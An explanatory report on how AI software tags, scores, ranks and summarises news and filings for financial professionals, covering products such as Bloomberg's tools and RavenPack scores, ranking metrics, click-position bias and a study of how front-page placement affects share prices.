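# AI filtering of information for financial professionals: ranking, alerts, machine summaries and the risks of relying on them

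## How documents reach a financial professional's screen

AI filtering software selects, orders and shortens news stories, company filings, earnings-call transcripts and research notes before a financial professional reads them. Some of this software scores documents and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Some of it alerts users when a document or event meets a stored condition. Since 2023 the large data vendors have also offered tools that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to condense one document or several hundred into a few lines.

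Software filters documents for financial professionals because there are too many to read. The Bloomberg Terminal, a subscription system for market data, news and messaging, carries material from more than 175,000 web, social and multimedia sources, which publish 1.5 million stories a day, according to InPublishing's *Investors harness Bloomberg’s expanded AI tools to discover and summarize news*. Bloomberg's own newsroom adds over 5,000 a day. *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), a company announcement published by Markets Media, gives a daily figure of 1.1 million "curated" stories, alongside research from more than 800 providers; the two figures probably count different things. At one second per story, a person would need almost thirteen days to get through 1.1 million stories.

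Even a search limited to one country or company can return a large number of articles. Bloomberg engineers Bambrick, Xu and colleagues (2020) reported in *NSTM* that a search for news about the U.K. returned 10,000 articles on a typical day, and one for Apple about 1,800. The U.S. securities regulator's filing system also takes in about 4,700 filings a day, according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) counts 203,746 overnight Reuters alerts, averaging 77 characters each, on 3,738 U.S.-listed firms in 2024. That is about one alert per firm per week, which an analyst with fifteen companies can manage, but around 800 per trading night for anyone who watches the whole market.

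### The readers and what they stand to lose

Research analysts study a set of companies, forecast their earnings and advise on their shares. Sell-side analysts work for brokers and publish for clients, while buy-side analysts work for the funds that invest. An analyst who misses a document may publish a forecast that clients who have read the document already know is wrong, and one who reads it late publishes after those clients have traded. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, count a report as prompt only if it appears within three days of a company's earnings announcement. Analysts have more to read in that time when several of their companies report together, and the paper cites an earlier finding by Driskill and colleagues that analysts respond significantly later when more than one of their companies reports on the same day.

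Traders may buy and sell within minutes, so much of the harm to them comes from documents that arrive late. A trader who has not seen a profit warning keeps quoting the old price, and someone who has seen it sells to them at that price. Portfolio managers decide what a fund holds over months or years, so an hour's delay often costs them little. Missing a document entirely can cost them a lot, because nothing prompts them to review a position they believe is sound.

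Compliance staff check that the firm and its clients obey the law. They look for events such as a new sanctions listing or a criminal charge against a client. Missing one breaches the rules and may lead to a fine, even if the market doesn't react. They may also have to show a regulator afterwards what they searched and when.

In this report, a document is material if it would change a competent professional's decision or require action. Whether a document is material depends on the reader. A client's indictment may be urgent for a compliance officer but irrelevant to a trader at the same firm, so a filter that suits one can fail the other.

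### One document's route to the screen

Suppose a regional newspaper in Slovakia reports that a fire has shut a factory that makes wiring for a large carmaker, and a portfolio manager in London owns the carmaker's shares. The article is the source document, meaning the original text before any machine has scored or shortened it. It must go through intake, tagging, scoring, ranking or alerting, and summarising before the manager reads anything. Much of what outsiders can know about these stages comes from a paper by Bambrick and colleagues on Key News Themes, a Bloomberg tool that turns news search results into a short list of topics.

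At intake, the platform collects the article only if the newspaper is among its sources. If it is not, a search of the terminal returns no results, just as it would if there had been no fire.

Tagging attaches labels for companies, topics, regions and people. *Migrating a Real-time News Classification Engine to Luwak/Lucene* (2017), the abstract of a Berlin Buzzwords conference talk, describes Bloomberg's system at the time, which had hundreds of thousands of rules and handled stories in more than 40 languages with an average delay below 50 milliseconds. Rules can only match what their writers anticipated. If the article names the factory's local operator but not the carmaker, the carmaker's tag may not attach, and the story would then appear in a search for the operator but not in one for the carmaker. A wrong tag can also hide a story. Bambrick and colleagues give the example of a search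 for e-commerce news that excludes anything tagged Amazon. Such a search also misses a story about a rival if it was wrongly tagged Amazon.

Next the software scores the article. A relevance score measures how much a document matters to a company, topic or user, and a novelty score measures how much it reports that has not already been published. Many systems also group similar stories, so that forty versions of one report take up a single line. Borderline stories can end up in the wrong group. If the factory fire is placed in a larger group about the carmaker's quarterly sales, the line on the screen will be about sales. To set the cut-off for grouping stories in Key News Themes, the engineers had people judge whether just over 1,000 pairs of articles belonged together, and the best setting scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no errors.

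The article can then reach the screen through a ranked list or an alert. In a ranked list, its position depends on methods described in the next section. Key News Themes, for example, fetches only the largest groups of stories that match a search, orders them mainly by size and shows the top few. On 31 January 2020, 13,858 stories matched a search for the U.K., and the five themes that Bambrick and colleagues print for that search contain 779 of them, based on the cluster sizes in the paper. Most of the rest were surely repeats or trivial stories, but a report carried by only one regional paper would also have been left out, because it is a group of one. An alert is sent only if the article's score passes a threshold.

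Limits on time and space also exclude documents, sometimes unexpectedly. *Augmenting Fundamental Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes briefs for investors. Its builders ranked their sources by importance, with company reports first, central bank decisions second, news articles seventh and analyst reports last. But the most popular companies had so many articles that the material reaching the model covered a single day. Quarterly reports seldom fall on any given day, so they dropped out, which in effect reversed the order of importance. The builders noticed the problem and put the latest financial report back in by hand, but a reader of the finished brief would have had little chance of noticing it.

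Summarising shortens the document itself. Key News Themes allows 50 characters per topic, and Bloomberg's newer news summaries run to three bullet points, so a fact from the ninth paragraph may be left out. Bambrick and colleagues also point out that changing one word can reverse a summary's meaning (a later section covers such errors). Summarising can delay news too. To answer quickly, Key News Themes stores finished overviews and serves 99.6% of requests from the store. The engineers give 30 minutes as an example of how often it rebuilds the popular ones, so a story that arrives just after a rebuild could take half an hour to appear.

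The manager then chooses what to read, and this is the first stage at which they know about the documents they skip. This choice now relies on AI too, since Bloomberg promotes its bullet-point summaries partly as a way to decide which stories to read in full.

Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the five stages before reading kept 95% of material documents, and the losses were independent, about 77% would reach the reader. Real losses are probably not independent, because an article in a minor language from a small paper is likely to do badly at several stages. If so, fewer documents are lost than this calculation implies, and the lost ones are often of the same kind.

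### The products in use in 2026

Key News Themes went live in 2019 and builds its topic lines by shortening sentences from the stories. Later tools write new text. FactSet, a data vendor popular with smaller brokers, announced an early one on 14 December 2023, a trial version of Mercury, which answers typed questions from the company's databases (FactSet 2023). The first users were junior bankers, and FactSet planned to extend it to investment firms in spring 2024. On 21 November 2024 the company announced a single assistant, built on an enhanced Mercury, for brokers and investors across its whole platform (FactSet 2024). Launch dates are a poor guide to how widely such tools are used, though. Xue and colleagues report that FactSet's preview programme for AI products had a little over 50 clients by the end of the company's 2024 financial year. FactSet had put its total client base at nearly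 8,000 when Mercury appeared.

Bloomberg opened its summaries of earnings calls to all terminal users in January 2024. They covered the large U.S. companies in the Russell 1000 index and the top 1,000 companies in Europe, according to Institutional Investor's *Bloomberg’s First Generative AI Tool Hits the Terminal*. Joyce Meng, a partner at the hedge fund Fact Capital, told the magazine that most of her team's job was "reading and synthesizing trends across companies", and that the summaries showed where in the material to look. Bloomberg set each summary beside the transcript, with links to the passages it was based on. Its head of AI engineering, Anju Kambadur, said in Tech Brew's *Bloomberg’s new AI tool aims to cut the drudge work* (2024) that the tool offers a quick answer and a pointer to the passage, "but please go look at it yourself."

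Bloomberg added news summaries a year later. Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries* that, from 15 January 2025, Bloomberg News stories carried three machine-written bullet points at the top. At first these appeared only on new stories by Bloomberg's own journalists, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. Bloomberg has since extended them to other sources and added AI Summary, which condenses a company's recent news into one overview with links. In April 2025, according to Xue and colleagues' chronology, it also launched Document Insights, which lets users ask questions across millions of company documents.

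ASKB, Bloomberg's conversational tool, entered public testing on 23 February 2026 and became generally available on 15 October, the date of Bloomberg's *Die nächste Evolutionsstufe von ASKB* (2026). When a user types a question, several AI agents (programs that carry out steps of a task on their own) search news, research, filings and data in parallel, and the tool writes one answer with references. This combines most of the pipeline into a single step for the reader. Readers can check the documents cited, but the references don't show which documents the agents passed over. With the October version, users can also add their own chats, worksheets and files, according to Bloomberg's *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026). They can also store their role, area of focus and preferences, according to Tarre's *Bloomberg brings ASKB AI to mobile with cross-device sync* (2026), so two colleagues who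 ask the same question may get different answers.

Capital IQ, S&P Global's data platform, released a question-answering tool called ChatIQ in November 2024. Google has since moved into financial research with the business version of its Gemini models, and its partners include Deutsche Bank and FactSet, according to Graham (2026). Some of the filtering is also moving inside banks and funds. On 29 September 2026, Bloomberg launched a connection that lets clients use their licensed data in their own AI applications (Bloomberg, 2026). In such a set-up, both the client's software and the vendor's affect which documents a person sees.

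Buyers of these tools can learn more about the data than about the AI that processes it. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, noted that Bloomberg publishes the historical accuracy of some of its datasets, measured against companies' reported figures, and called the accuracy of the AI layer on top of the data "a separate question".

### Measuring a filter

Three numbers help show how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are material. Recall is the share of material documents that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all incoming documents that are material, and it is the same whichever filter a firm buys.

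Suppose a filter receives 10,000 documents a day, of which 50 are material, a base rate of 0.5%. The filter has 90% recall and also flags 5% of the documents that are not material. Each of those flags is a false alarm, and each material document the filter fails to flag is a missed document.

| | Material | Not material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 498 | about 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,452 | about 9,457 |
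| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 543 documents the filter flags, 45 are material, a precision of about 8%. The filter catches 90% of material documents and wrongly flags only 5% of immaterial ones, but just 50 of the 10,000 documents are material, so the false alarms far outnumber the correct flags. If 500 were material, the same filter would reach a precision of nearly 49%. To match that with only 50, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to under 0.5%. The filter is still useful, because a flagged document is more than sixteen times as likely to be material as one picked at random, which has a 0.5% chance.

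Users can estimate precision from experience because they see the false alarms. Recall is much harder for them to judge, because the 5 missed documents are among the 9,457 that nobody opened, about one in every 1,900.

At a minute each, the 543 flagged documents would take nine hours to read, so a reader will be drawn to shorter lists and summaries, and will have less time to check either. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what it did not flag, without checking. Overreliance is depending on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. A portfolio manager who takes the absence of alerts as proof that nothing has happened at the carmaker's suppliers is showing automation bias and, with a filter that misses one material document in ten, very likely overreliance too.

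## How documents are tagged, scored and ranked

News of a fire at a Slovak factory reaches a carmaker's shareholder only if software tags the article with the carmaker's name. Scores and rankings depend on these tags, so a wrongly tagged story is likely to get a wrong score, and a story without the right tag may get no score.

### Recognising company names

To tag a company, software finds the words in a story that look like a company name and then works out which company they mean. This second step, called entity linking, is difficult because different companies share names and one company may go by several. Ding, Chaudhri and colleagues (2024), in *JEL*, describe a system that JPMorgan Chase built to alert its staff to news about companies in its database. They give the example of two companies called Lumier, one in software and one in LED lighting, where an alert about one is useless to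 someone who follows the other.

The simplest approach is to compare spellings. The JPMorgan system strips punctuation and shortens standard endings, so that "PayPal Holdings, Inc." becomes "paypalhlds", and then cuts the result into pieces of two to five characters. Names that share many pieces probably belong to the same company, which is how the system links "Salarius Pharm LLC" to "Salarius Pharmaceuticals". Spelling can't separate the two Lumiers, so the system also compares the words around the name in the story with a short description of each company in the database. It adds the differences in spelling and meaning and tags the company with the smallest total.

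The system had a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 100% on its test data, compared with 87% and 88% for the better of two plain spelling methods. The test was easier than real news because Ding and colleagues excluded every pair of names that were between 50% and 75% similar. There were too many of these pairs to label by hand, and they were too complicated to label by machine. Real news contains many such pairs, so the system probably makes more errors in use. *JEL: A Novel Model Linking Knowledge Graph entities to News Mentions* (Kishelev, Bhadani and colleagues, 2025) describes a later JPMorgan model that links people's names. It can tell David Davis the British politician from David Davis the American businessman, whereas a spelling match treats them as one person. Its recall was 95% on articles that also named the person's company and 85% on a noisier set, although some of the labels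 in the noisier set were wrong.

Comparing spellings doesn't work when a company's name in a story has nothing in common with its official one. *Extracting Structured Insights from Financial News* (2024) gives the example of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The system in that paper asks a language model for the company's ticker (its stock-exchange code), compares spellings if the ticker is wrong, and then asks the model to confirm the match. If the model does not confirm it, the system drops the company name. This avoids a false tag, but the story won't appear under that company.

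Lists of aliases help software match the names in a story to companies. RavenPack, a vendor of scored news data, records short names, abbreviations and subsidiaries with their dates, so that its software can match a name that was in use when the story came out. Newer systems build such lists with language models. The system in *EnSI-RAG* (2026) extracts current and former company names in English and Chinese from financial reports. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, describes another that stores each variant it has matched for reuse. This saves work, but a wrong match would affect every later story that used the same variant.

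### Assigning topics

Software assigns topics using either rules that people write or classifiers that learn from labelled examples. One rule in RavenPack (2020) matches the headline "Citadel Broadcasting Files for Bankruptcy in New York" by looking for a company, a form of the verb "file", the word "for", a term for bankruptcy, the word "in" and a place. In the talk *Search at Bloomberg*, Meij (2022), Bloomberg's head of AI search, described rules as precise but slow to write and hard to keep up to date. Classifiers require less writing but a lot of labelled text. The London Stock Exchange Group runs more than 2,000 trained topic models on each story, according to its *Harvesting insights from Text*.

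Trained models are not always better. The Reserve Bank of Australia interviews about 75 businesses and other organisations a month. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests two ways of finding the paragraphs in the bank's interview notes that concern wages or labour. The bank's researchers compared each method with the consensus of three experts who labelled 600 paragraphs.

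| Compared with the consensus of three experts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the experts | 99% | 91% |
| Keyword list | 89% | 97% |
| Language model | 96% | 73% |

The language model missed more than a quarter of the relevant paragraphs, while the keyword list missed only 3%. The conditions favoured keywords, because the notes follow a template and the bank's own economists helped to compile the list. A keyword list would probably miss more in news, which comes from thousands of writers with different vocabularies. Wages are also an easy topic, and in a smaller check, precision was lower for vaguer topics such as financing conditions.

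The model's recall also depends on a threshold that the user sets. The model gives every topic a probability for each paragraph, and the tool attaches the topic's tag if the probability meets the threshold. The researchers give the example of a paragraph about a firm that moved its staff to individual contracts and left hourly rates unchanged. The model gave "wages" 0.91 and "prices" 0.89, although the paragraph does not mention the firm's prices. A threshold of 0.9 attaches only the correct tag, "wages". A threshold of 0.85 would attach both tags, and 0.95 would attach neither.

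### How RavenPack builds its scores

RavenPack sells its scores to funds and trading firms, whose programs often act on them without anyone reading the story. RavenPack's *User Guide and Service Overview for WRDS Users* (2016) and its 2020 guide to a newer version explain the scores in unusual detail. Each company in a story gets a relevance score from 0 to 100, and RavenPack treats a company scoring above 75 as significantly relevant.

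| The company's place in the story | 2016 guide | 2020 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Key role in an event | 100 | 100 if the event is the first in the headline |
| Otherwise in the headline | usually 90–99 | 90–99 |
| Only in the body | usually below 90 | 0–89 |
| Broker that issues a rating, in the headline | 20 | 90–99 |
| Source of the story | 10 | 10 |

The 2016 and 2020 versions treat brokers differently. Suppose a fund follows JP Morgan and keeps only stories that score 90 or more. Under the 2020 rules it would see every headline in which JP Morgan upgrades another company's shares, but under the 2016 rules it would see none. A threshold that worked with one version may therefore need resetting for the next.

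The score mostly measures how prominent a company is in the text, which can differ from how much the news matters to it. A headline about a company's charity run can score above 90, while a fraud inquiry that first appears in the ninth paragraph scores less. RavenPack also doesn't score companies that a story doesn't name. Its own example is a story about Yahoo that might well matter to Google. If the article about the factory fire didn't name the carmaker, the carmaker would get no score, so lowering the threshold would not help.

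The novelty score in the 2016 guide depends on how many similar stories appeared in the previous 24 hours. The first story about an event scores 100, and later stories about the same type of event and the same companies score 75, 56, 42, 32 and so on, each about three-quarters of the one before. If similar stories arrive at 8:00, 9:00 and 20:00 on Monday and at 10:00 on Tuesday, they score 100, 75, 56 and 75. The Tuesday story scores higher than the one before it because the first two stories are by then more than 24 hours old and no longer count.

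Counting is fast but crude. A second story reporting that a product recall has doubled in size gets 75, even though the new figure may be the most important fact so far, while an old story republished after two quiet days gets 100. The 2020 version partly addresses both problems. It treats two events as similar only if details such as percentages and amounts also match, and it reports the number of days since the last similar event, looking back up to a year.

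The novelty score also depends on which company or country it is calculated for. RavenPack has published its records for two headlines about the Malaysia Airlines plane that crashed in Ukraine on 17 July 2014. A Dow Jones headline arrived at 15:12 and got a novelty score of 100 for Ukraine. A Daily Express headline arrived 16 minutes later and also got 100, but for the airline. The Dow Jones headline had mentioned only a "Malaysian passenger plane", so the later story was presumably the first to name the airline.

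A sentiment score indicates whether news is good or bad for a company. In the 2016 guide it runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. RavenPack surveyed financial experts on how good or bad each type of event usually is, and used their answers to set a range of scores for each type. Figures in the story then determine the score within that range, so a company that beats its earnings forecast by 70% scores higher than one that beats it by 1%. RavenPack also publishes a composite score that combines five classifiers. Some use lists of positive and negative words, and others were trained on stories that experts had labelled. The Handbook of News Analytics in Finance's *Sentiment Analytics Overview* also describes both methods. For the Daily Express headline about the crash, the event score was 29, which is clearly negative, but the composite was 50 because all five classifiers returned neutral,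 perhaps because most of them specialise in subjects such as earnings and mergers.

Sentiment also depends on whose interests the labels reflect. The Australian researchers used FinBERT, a language model trained on financial news that people had labelled by its likely effect on a company's share price. It gave 0.95 out of 1 to a sentence about wages rising by 4% and −0.96 to one about very low wage growth. An investor worried about inflation might score both sentences the other way round. (A later section covers what wrong scores do to markets.)

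### Retrieving candidates and reordering them

Search engines rank in two steps because a good ranking model is too slow to run on every document. A fast search picks out candidates, and the model then reorders the best of them. Bloomberg's engineers have described how they do this with Solr, free search software that replaced the company's own system. They also contribute code to Solr.

The fast search uses an index that lists the documents containing each word and tag. *Semantic Search at Bloomberg* (Meij, 2017) explains that Bloomberg converts both stories and queries into companies, people and topics, so an English query can find a story in Portuguese. This matters because news often appears first in the language of the country where it happens, and more than a third of Bloomberg's news queries covered at least two languages. The search leaves out stories from sources the user has not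 paid for or has switched off.

The candidates then need a rough order. Ceccarelli and Nilsson (2017), in *Learning to Rank FTW!*, show a formula of the kind that engineers used to adjust by hand:

score = 2.3 × text match + 4.5 × title match + 5.2 × description match + 0.1 × length + 1.3 × freshness

The three match terms use BM25, a standard measure that rises when a document contains the query's words often, especially rare ones. Hand-set weights like these are hard to get right because a change that improves a search for Apple may worsen one for copper, and only an expert in the subject is likely to notice.

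Learning to rank replaces the hand-set weights with a model trained on examples. Judgments of how good each document is for a query come from people or usage records. Engineers calculate features of each document, such as whether its title matches the query, how old it is, whether it comes from Bloomberg and how popular it is. Features can also draw on what the user has opened before. The training program then looks for the combination of features that best reproduces the judgments. Of the two methods in the talk, RankSVM learns from pairs of documents in which one is better than the other, and LambdaMART adds up the results of many small decision trees.

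Ceccarelli and Nilsson print one such tree. A document whose title doesn't match the query scores −100. One whose title matches scores 75 if its freshness is above 0.5 and 50 otherwise. Freshness in their example is 1 ÷ (1 + age in years), so a new document has a freshness of 1, a day-old one 0.997 and a year-old one 0.5. That suits the Wikipedia articles in their demonstration, but a news ranker would need freshness to fall much faster. With this tree, the factory fire article would rank at the bottom of a search for the carmaker unless the carmaker's name was in the title.

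In the talk's example, the trained model reorders only the top 100 candidates, which is 1% of the articles on a day with 10,000 about the U.K. A story that the rough formula ranks 101st stays out of the top 100, however highly the trained model would have scored it.

### What language models have changed

Keyword search can miss a story that uses different words from the query. Search by meaning tries to fix this by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a dense vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A query about a "plant closure" can then find an article about a fire that stopped production at a factory. Bloomberg said in its sponsor's statement for SIGIR 2025, a conference on search, that the terminal's search used dense vectors and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the passages the search finds.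 Bloomberg gave no figures for how much this had improved the results.

Search by meaning can introduce its own errors. "Raises its forecast" and "cuts its forecast" share most of their words and may get similar vectors, although traders would respond to them in opposite ways. Users also have more trouble seeing why a document is missing, because they can inspect a list of keywords and add one, but can't do much with the several hundred unlabelled numbers in a vector.

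Language models now also select and tag documents before anyone searches. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial news product in which a model reads each article and keeps it if it concerns the company and is important enough. The product also removed duplicates, and retained 4.57 million of more than 70 million articles, about one in fifteen. To tag these by type of event, the researchers had a large model label some 129,000 articles and trained a small model to imitate it. The small model chose the same main tag 87.5% of the time, and 94% when it was confident. The large model handled the 15% of articles about which the small one was least certain. The tagging cost $156 in total, so a small fund could afford the method. However, the percentages measure agreement between the two models, and the small model will have learned any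 mistakes that the large one made consistently.

The same researchers measured novelty by using vectors to group articles with similar titles and summaries. They found that 55% of articles were follow-ups to a story already running. Merger stories lasted 12.9 trading days on average, compared with 0.9 for product launches. A fixed 24-hour window like the one in RavenPack's 2016 guide therefore suits launches much better than mergers.

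### Measuring the quality of a ranking

Precision and recall ignore order, so engineers usually judge a ranking by nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. People grade each document, for example from 0 for useless to 3 for essential. If gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i, then

DCG = sum over all positions of (2^gᵢ − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG ÷ DCG of the best possible order

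The top half of the fraction makes high grades count for much more, since a grade of 3 is worth 7 points, a 2 is worth 3 and a 0 nothing. The bottom half reduces the value of lower positions. It is 1 for the first position, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. For three stories graded 3, 2 and 0:

| Order of grades | Calculation | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 7 + 3 ÷ 1.58 + 0 | 8.89 | 1.00 |
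| 3, 0, 2 | 7 + 0 + 3 ÷ 2 | 8.50 | 0.96 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 + 3 ÷ 1.58 + 7 ÷ 2 | 5.39 | 0.61 |

In this example, even the worst possible order, with the useless story first and the essential one last, has an nDCG of 0.61, so the measure is better for comparing rankers on the same searches than for judging one alone. Bambrick and colleagues used it to choose a model that picks summary lines for Key News Themes. Over the first five places, an untrained method scored 0.61 and two trained ones scored 0.64. The engineers kept the untrained method because it was simpler.

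The biggest weakness of nDCG is that it usually covers only the documents that the search retrieved. Suppose the search missed a fourth story, also graded 3. The order 3, 2, 0 still scores a perfect 1.00, because the best possible order includes only the three retrieved stories. If the missing story counted, the best order would be 3, 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 12.92, and the score would fall to 0.69. But someone would have to find and grade that story by another route, and nobody can do that completely for a collection of millions.

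Even for the documents it covers, nDCG leaves out things that matter in finance. Two copies of the same essential story each get 7 points, although the second adds nothing. A story also gets the same points whether it arrives at once or an hour late. And because engineers average nDCG over many searches, a ranker's average can rise when it improves on thousands of routine queries, even if it gets worse on the rare one about a bankruptcy.

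### Where training labels come from

The most direct way to get labels is to ask people to grade documents, but experts are expensive and their grades go out of date. Meij (2022) listed this as an open problem at Bloomberg, since a story that was essential in the morning may be useless by the afternoon. Labels can also come from existing data. *LEDGER* (Moslonka and Randrianarivo, 2026) used 31 financial figures from each of 4,999 annual reports to produce 118,048 questions, with judgments of which pages answer them. These labels cover only questions whose answer is a figure. RavenPack trained its news impact score on how volatile a large company's shares were in the two hours after a headline, so a story that takes a week to affect the price would count as unimportant.

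Clicks are cheaper than any of these, and every search produces more of them. Engineers can also use how long a reader stays on a story, or whether they rephrase the search. The trouble is that people can only click on what they see, and they mostly see what the ranker has already put near the top. (The next section deals with how strongly position affects attention.)

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. All of them see story A, which is ranked first, and half also see story B, which is ranked second. Story A gets clicks from 40% of the people who see it and B from 60%, so B is the better story. But A gets more clicks in total, 400 against 300, so a ranker trained on these totals keeps it first. After ten days of this, A leads by 4,000 clicks to 3,000. This looks like stronger evidence for A, but A leads only because more people see it.

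### Correcting for position

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims and colleagues proposed a correction that weights each click by the inverse of the propensity, which is the chance that the user saw the document. In the example, each click on A counts once because every user saw A, and each click on B counts twice because only half of them saw B.

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Corrected A | Corrected B |
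|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in first place | 400 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| B in first place | 200 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

The corrected totals put B ahead, and they are the same whichever story is on top, so the ranker's earlier ordering no longer reinforces itself. The method assumes that people click on a relevant document if they see it, as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out, but professionals often don't. A trader who reads the headline "Carmaker cuts profit forecast" may sell at once without opening the story, and the ranker would treat a highly material document as irrelevant.

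The correction also needs the right propensities. If the engineers in the example thought that 80% of users saw the second story, B's corrected total would be 375 and A would stay on top. One common formula, given in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), is (1 ÷ position)^η, where η sets how quickly attention falls. With η at 1, the tenth document has a 10% chance of being seen, so each click on it counts as ten. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) instead based its weights on how often people clicked at each position in a real search engine. A click in tenth place then counted as only 2.51, which matches the formula with η at 0.4. But if the top documents got more clicks partly because they were better, weights based on click rates also remove some of their real advantage.

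Many companies therefore use a two-tower model, which has two parts trained together. One predicts how relevant a document is, and the other predicts from its position whether the user looked at it. Relevance and the effect of position are hard to separate because a good ranker puts relevant documents first, which makes position a strong clue to relevance. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) describes how such a model can use position as a shortcut and learn little from the documents. Hager (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded*, cites studies in which these models got worse as the ranker that had collected the clicks got better, and found the same effect in new experiments.

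If document A is always first and B always second, no amount of click data can show how much of A's lead comes from its position, because there is no other ordering to compare. The full version of *Unidentified and Confounded* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models of this kind can recover the two effects only if documents change places often enough to connect all the positions. Engineers can arrange this by swapping some results at random, but some users then see a worse order. That matters little in a shopping search but could matter a lot to a trader in the minutes after a profit warning.

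Financial platforms also have far fewer users than a web search engine, and Meij (2022) asked how to train a ranker with so few. News goes stale within hours, often before a story has collected enough clicks to learn from. Low positions in the ranking make the shortage of clicks worse. A click on a story that only one user in 500 sees gets a weight of 500, so a single accidental click can push the story to the top.

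Weighting clicks cannot help a document that no user saw, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight. This applies to every story the fast search missed and to most of those it ranked too low for the trained model to consider. If the factory fire article lacks the carmaker's tag, clicks can never show that it belonged in a search for the carmaker.

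## What a story's position does to attention and prices

Correcting clicks for position makes sense only if people look mostly at the top of a list. *Front‐Page News* (Fedyk, 2024) measured how a story's position affects finance professionals' attention and share prices. In the ten minutes after publication, trading volume was 240% higher and absolute excess returns were 176% larger for stories at the top of the Bloomberg terminal's news screen than for equally important stories lower down. An excess return is the part of a share's price change that the market as a whole doesn't explain, and "absolute" means that rises and falls both count as positive.

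### How the study compared equal stories

Editors put important news at the top, so top stories would move prices more even if position had no effect. To separate the effect of position from that of importance, Fedyk needed equally important stories in different positions, and Bloomberg's layout happened to provide them. *Front Page News* (Fedyk, 2017), an earlier draft, explains how the screen worked in 2014 and 2015. New stories appeared at the top of a scrolling list and pushed older ones down. Above the list were up to three fixed slots, which Fedyk calls the front page, for stories by Bloomberg's own journalists. The editors' label determined which stories could get a slot.

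| Editors' label | Place on the screen |
|---|---|
| Primary important | Always on the front page, replacing a story already there |
| Secondary important | On the front page only if a slot is free at the moment of publication |
| All other | Never on the front page |

The study compares secondary important stories with each other. Whether one got a front-page slot depended on how many primary stories had come out shortly before, not on its own content. For example, a report that T-Mobile planned to reject a $15 billion offer missed the front page, while one about a new E. coli outbreak at Chipotle got on. Stories that got a slot kept it for half an hour to an hour on average.

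Fedyk collected 4,887 secondary stories about U.S.-listed companies published during the working day between March 2014 and December 2015. Counting each story once for every company tagged in it gives 8,233 cases, of which 1,274 (about 15%) were on the front page. Fedyk then matched the stories to second-by-second share prices and trading volumes.

The comparison would fail if editors had put the better stories in the free slots. But they seldom had two stories to choose between, because only 1.4% of front-page secondary stories came out within a minute of one that missed the front page. An editor could have held a story back until a slot came free, but this was probably rare because news agencies compete to publish first.

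Free slots were also more common at quiet times, when readers might pay more attention to any story. To test this, Fedyk compared stories that missed the front page. Those from quiet times drew, if anything, smaller reactions than those from busy times.

A program that sorts text by topic also found no systematic difference between the two groups of stories. In a survey, 150 finance professionals saw pairs of headlines without their positions and picked the one they thought likely to have more impact. They chose the front-page headline 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. The same people chose primary over secondary headlines 61% of the time, so the survey could detect a difference in importance, though perhaps not a small one.

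### What happened to prices

A 240% increase means that volume was 3.4 times as high, and a 176% increase means that the price moved 2.76 times as far. If a secondary story moved a share by 0.2% in ten minutes, an equally important story on the front page would have moved it by about 0.55%.

The gap later closed. Fedyk reports that prices fully reflected front-page stories within an hour of publication but took more than two days to reflect stories of similar importance elsewhere on the screen. Position therefore mostly changed how quickly prices adjusted and had little effect on where they ended up.

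The 2017 draft includes a simple model of why this happens. Some investors have seen the news and others have not, and the price is a weighted average of what the two groups believe:

price = (old value + F × k × value implied by the news) ÷ (1 + F × k)

F is the share of investors who have seen the story, and k is the uncertainty about the company's value before the news divided by the uncertainty in the news, both measured as variances. Suppose the old value is $100, the news points to $80, and k is 1. If everyone has seen the story, the price is $90, halfway between the two because the news is as uncertain as the old value. If 10% have seen it, the price is $98.18, and if 30% have, it is $95.38. A front-page slot raises F sooner and keeps raising it for as long as the story stays up.

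The model assumes that people who haven't read the story learn nothing from watching the price fall. That assumption is too strong for professional traders, who often look for news when a price moves, but a delay of two days suggests that many still miss news.

Fedyk argues that the timing of the price changes doesn't fit the idea that readers traded more because they took a slot as a sign that the editors thought the story important. Among front-page stories, primary ones had larger immediate price effects than secondary ones, but no extra drift afterwards. Front-page placement did produce extra drift, which lasted about as long as the stories kept their slots, and prices after the other stories then caught up, as one would expect if people were still noticing the news. Some readers may also have drawn conclusions from the slot, but that alone would not explain the slow catching up.

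### Who gains and who loses during the delay

Suppose a share trades at $50 and a bad story will eventually lower its price to $49. The story misses the front page, and ten minutes later the price is $49.90. A trader who has read the story sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $49.90 and buys them back when the price reaches $49, for a profit of $9,000 before costs. The buyers of those shares paid $9,000 more than they would have if the price had already adjusted.

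If the same story had been on the front page, the price after ten minutes would have been about $49.72, by the study's ratio. The trader would have made about $7,200, and an hour after publication there would have been nothing left to gain. Stories away from the top are therefore worth more to those who find them, and for longer. Funds whose programs read every story regardless of its position probably benefit, as do analysts who run narrow searches on the companies they cover.

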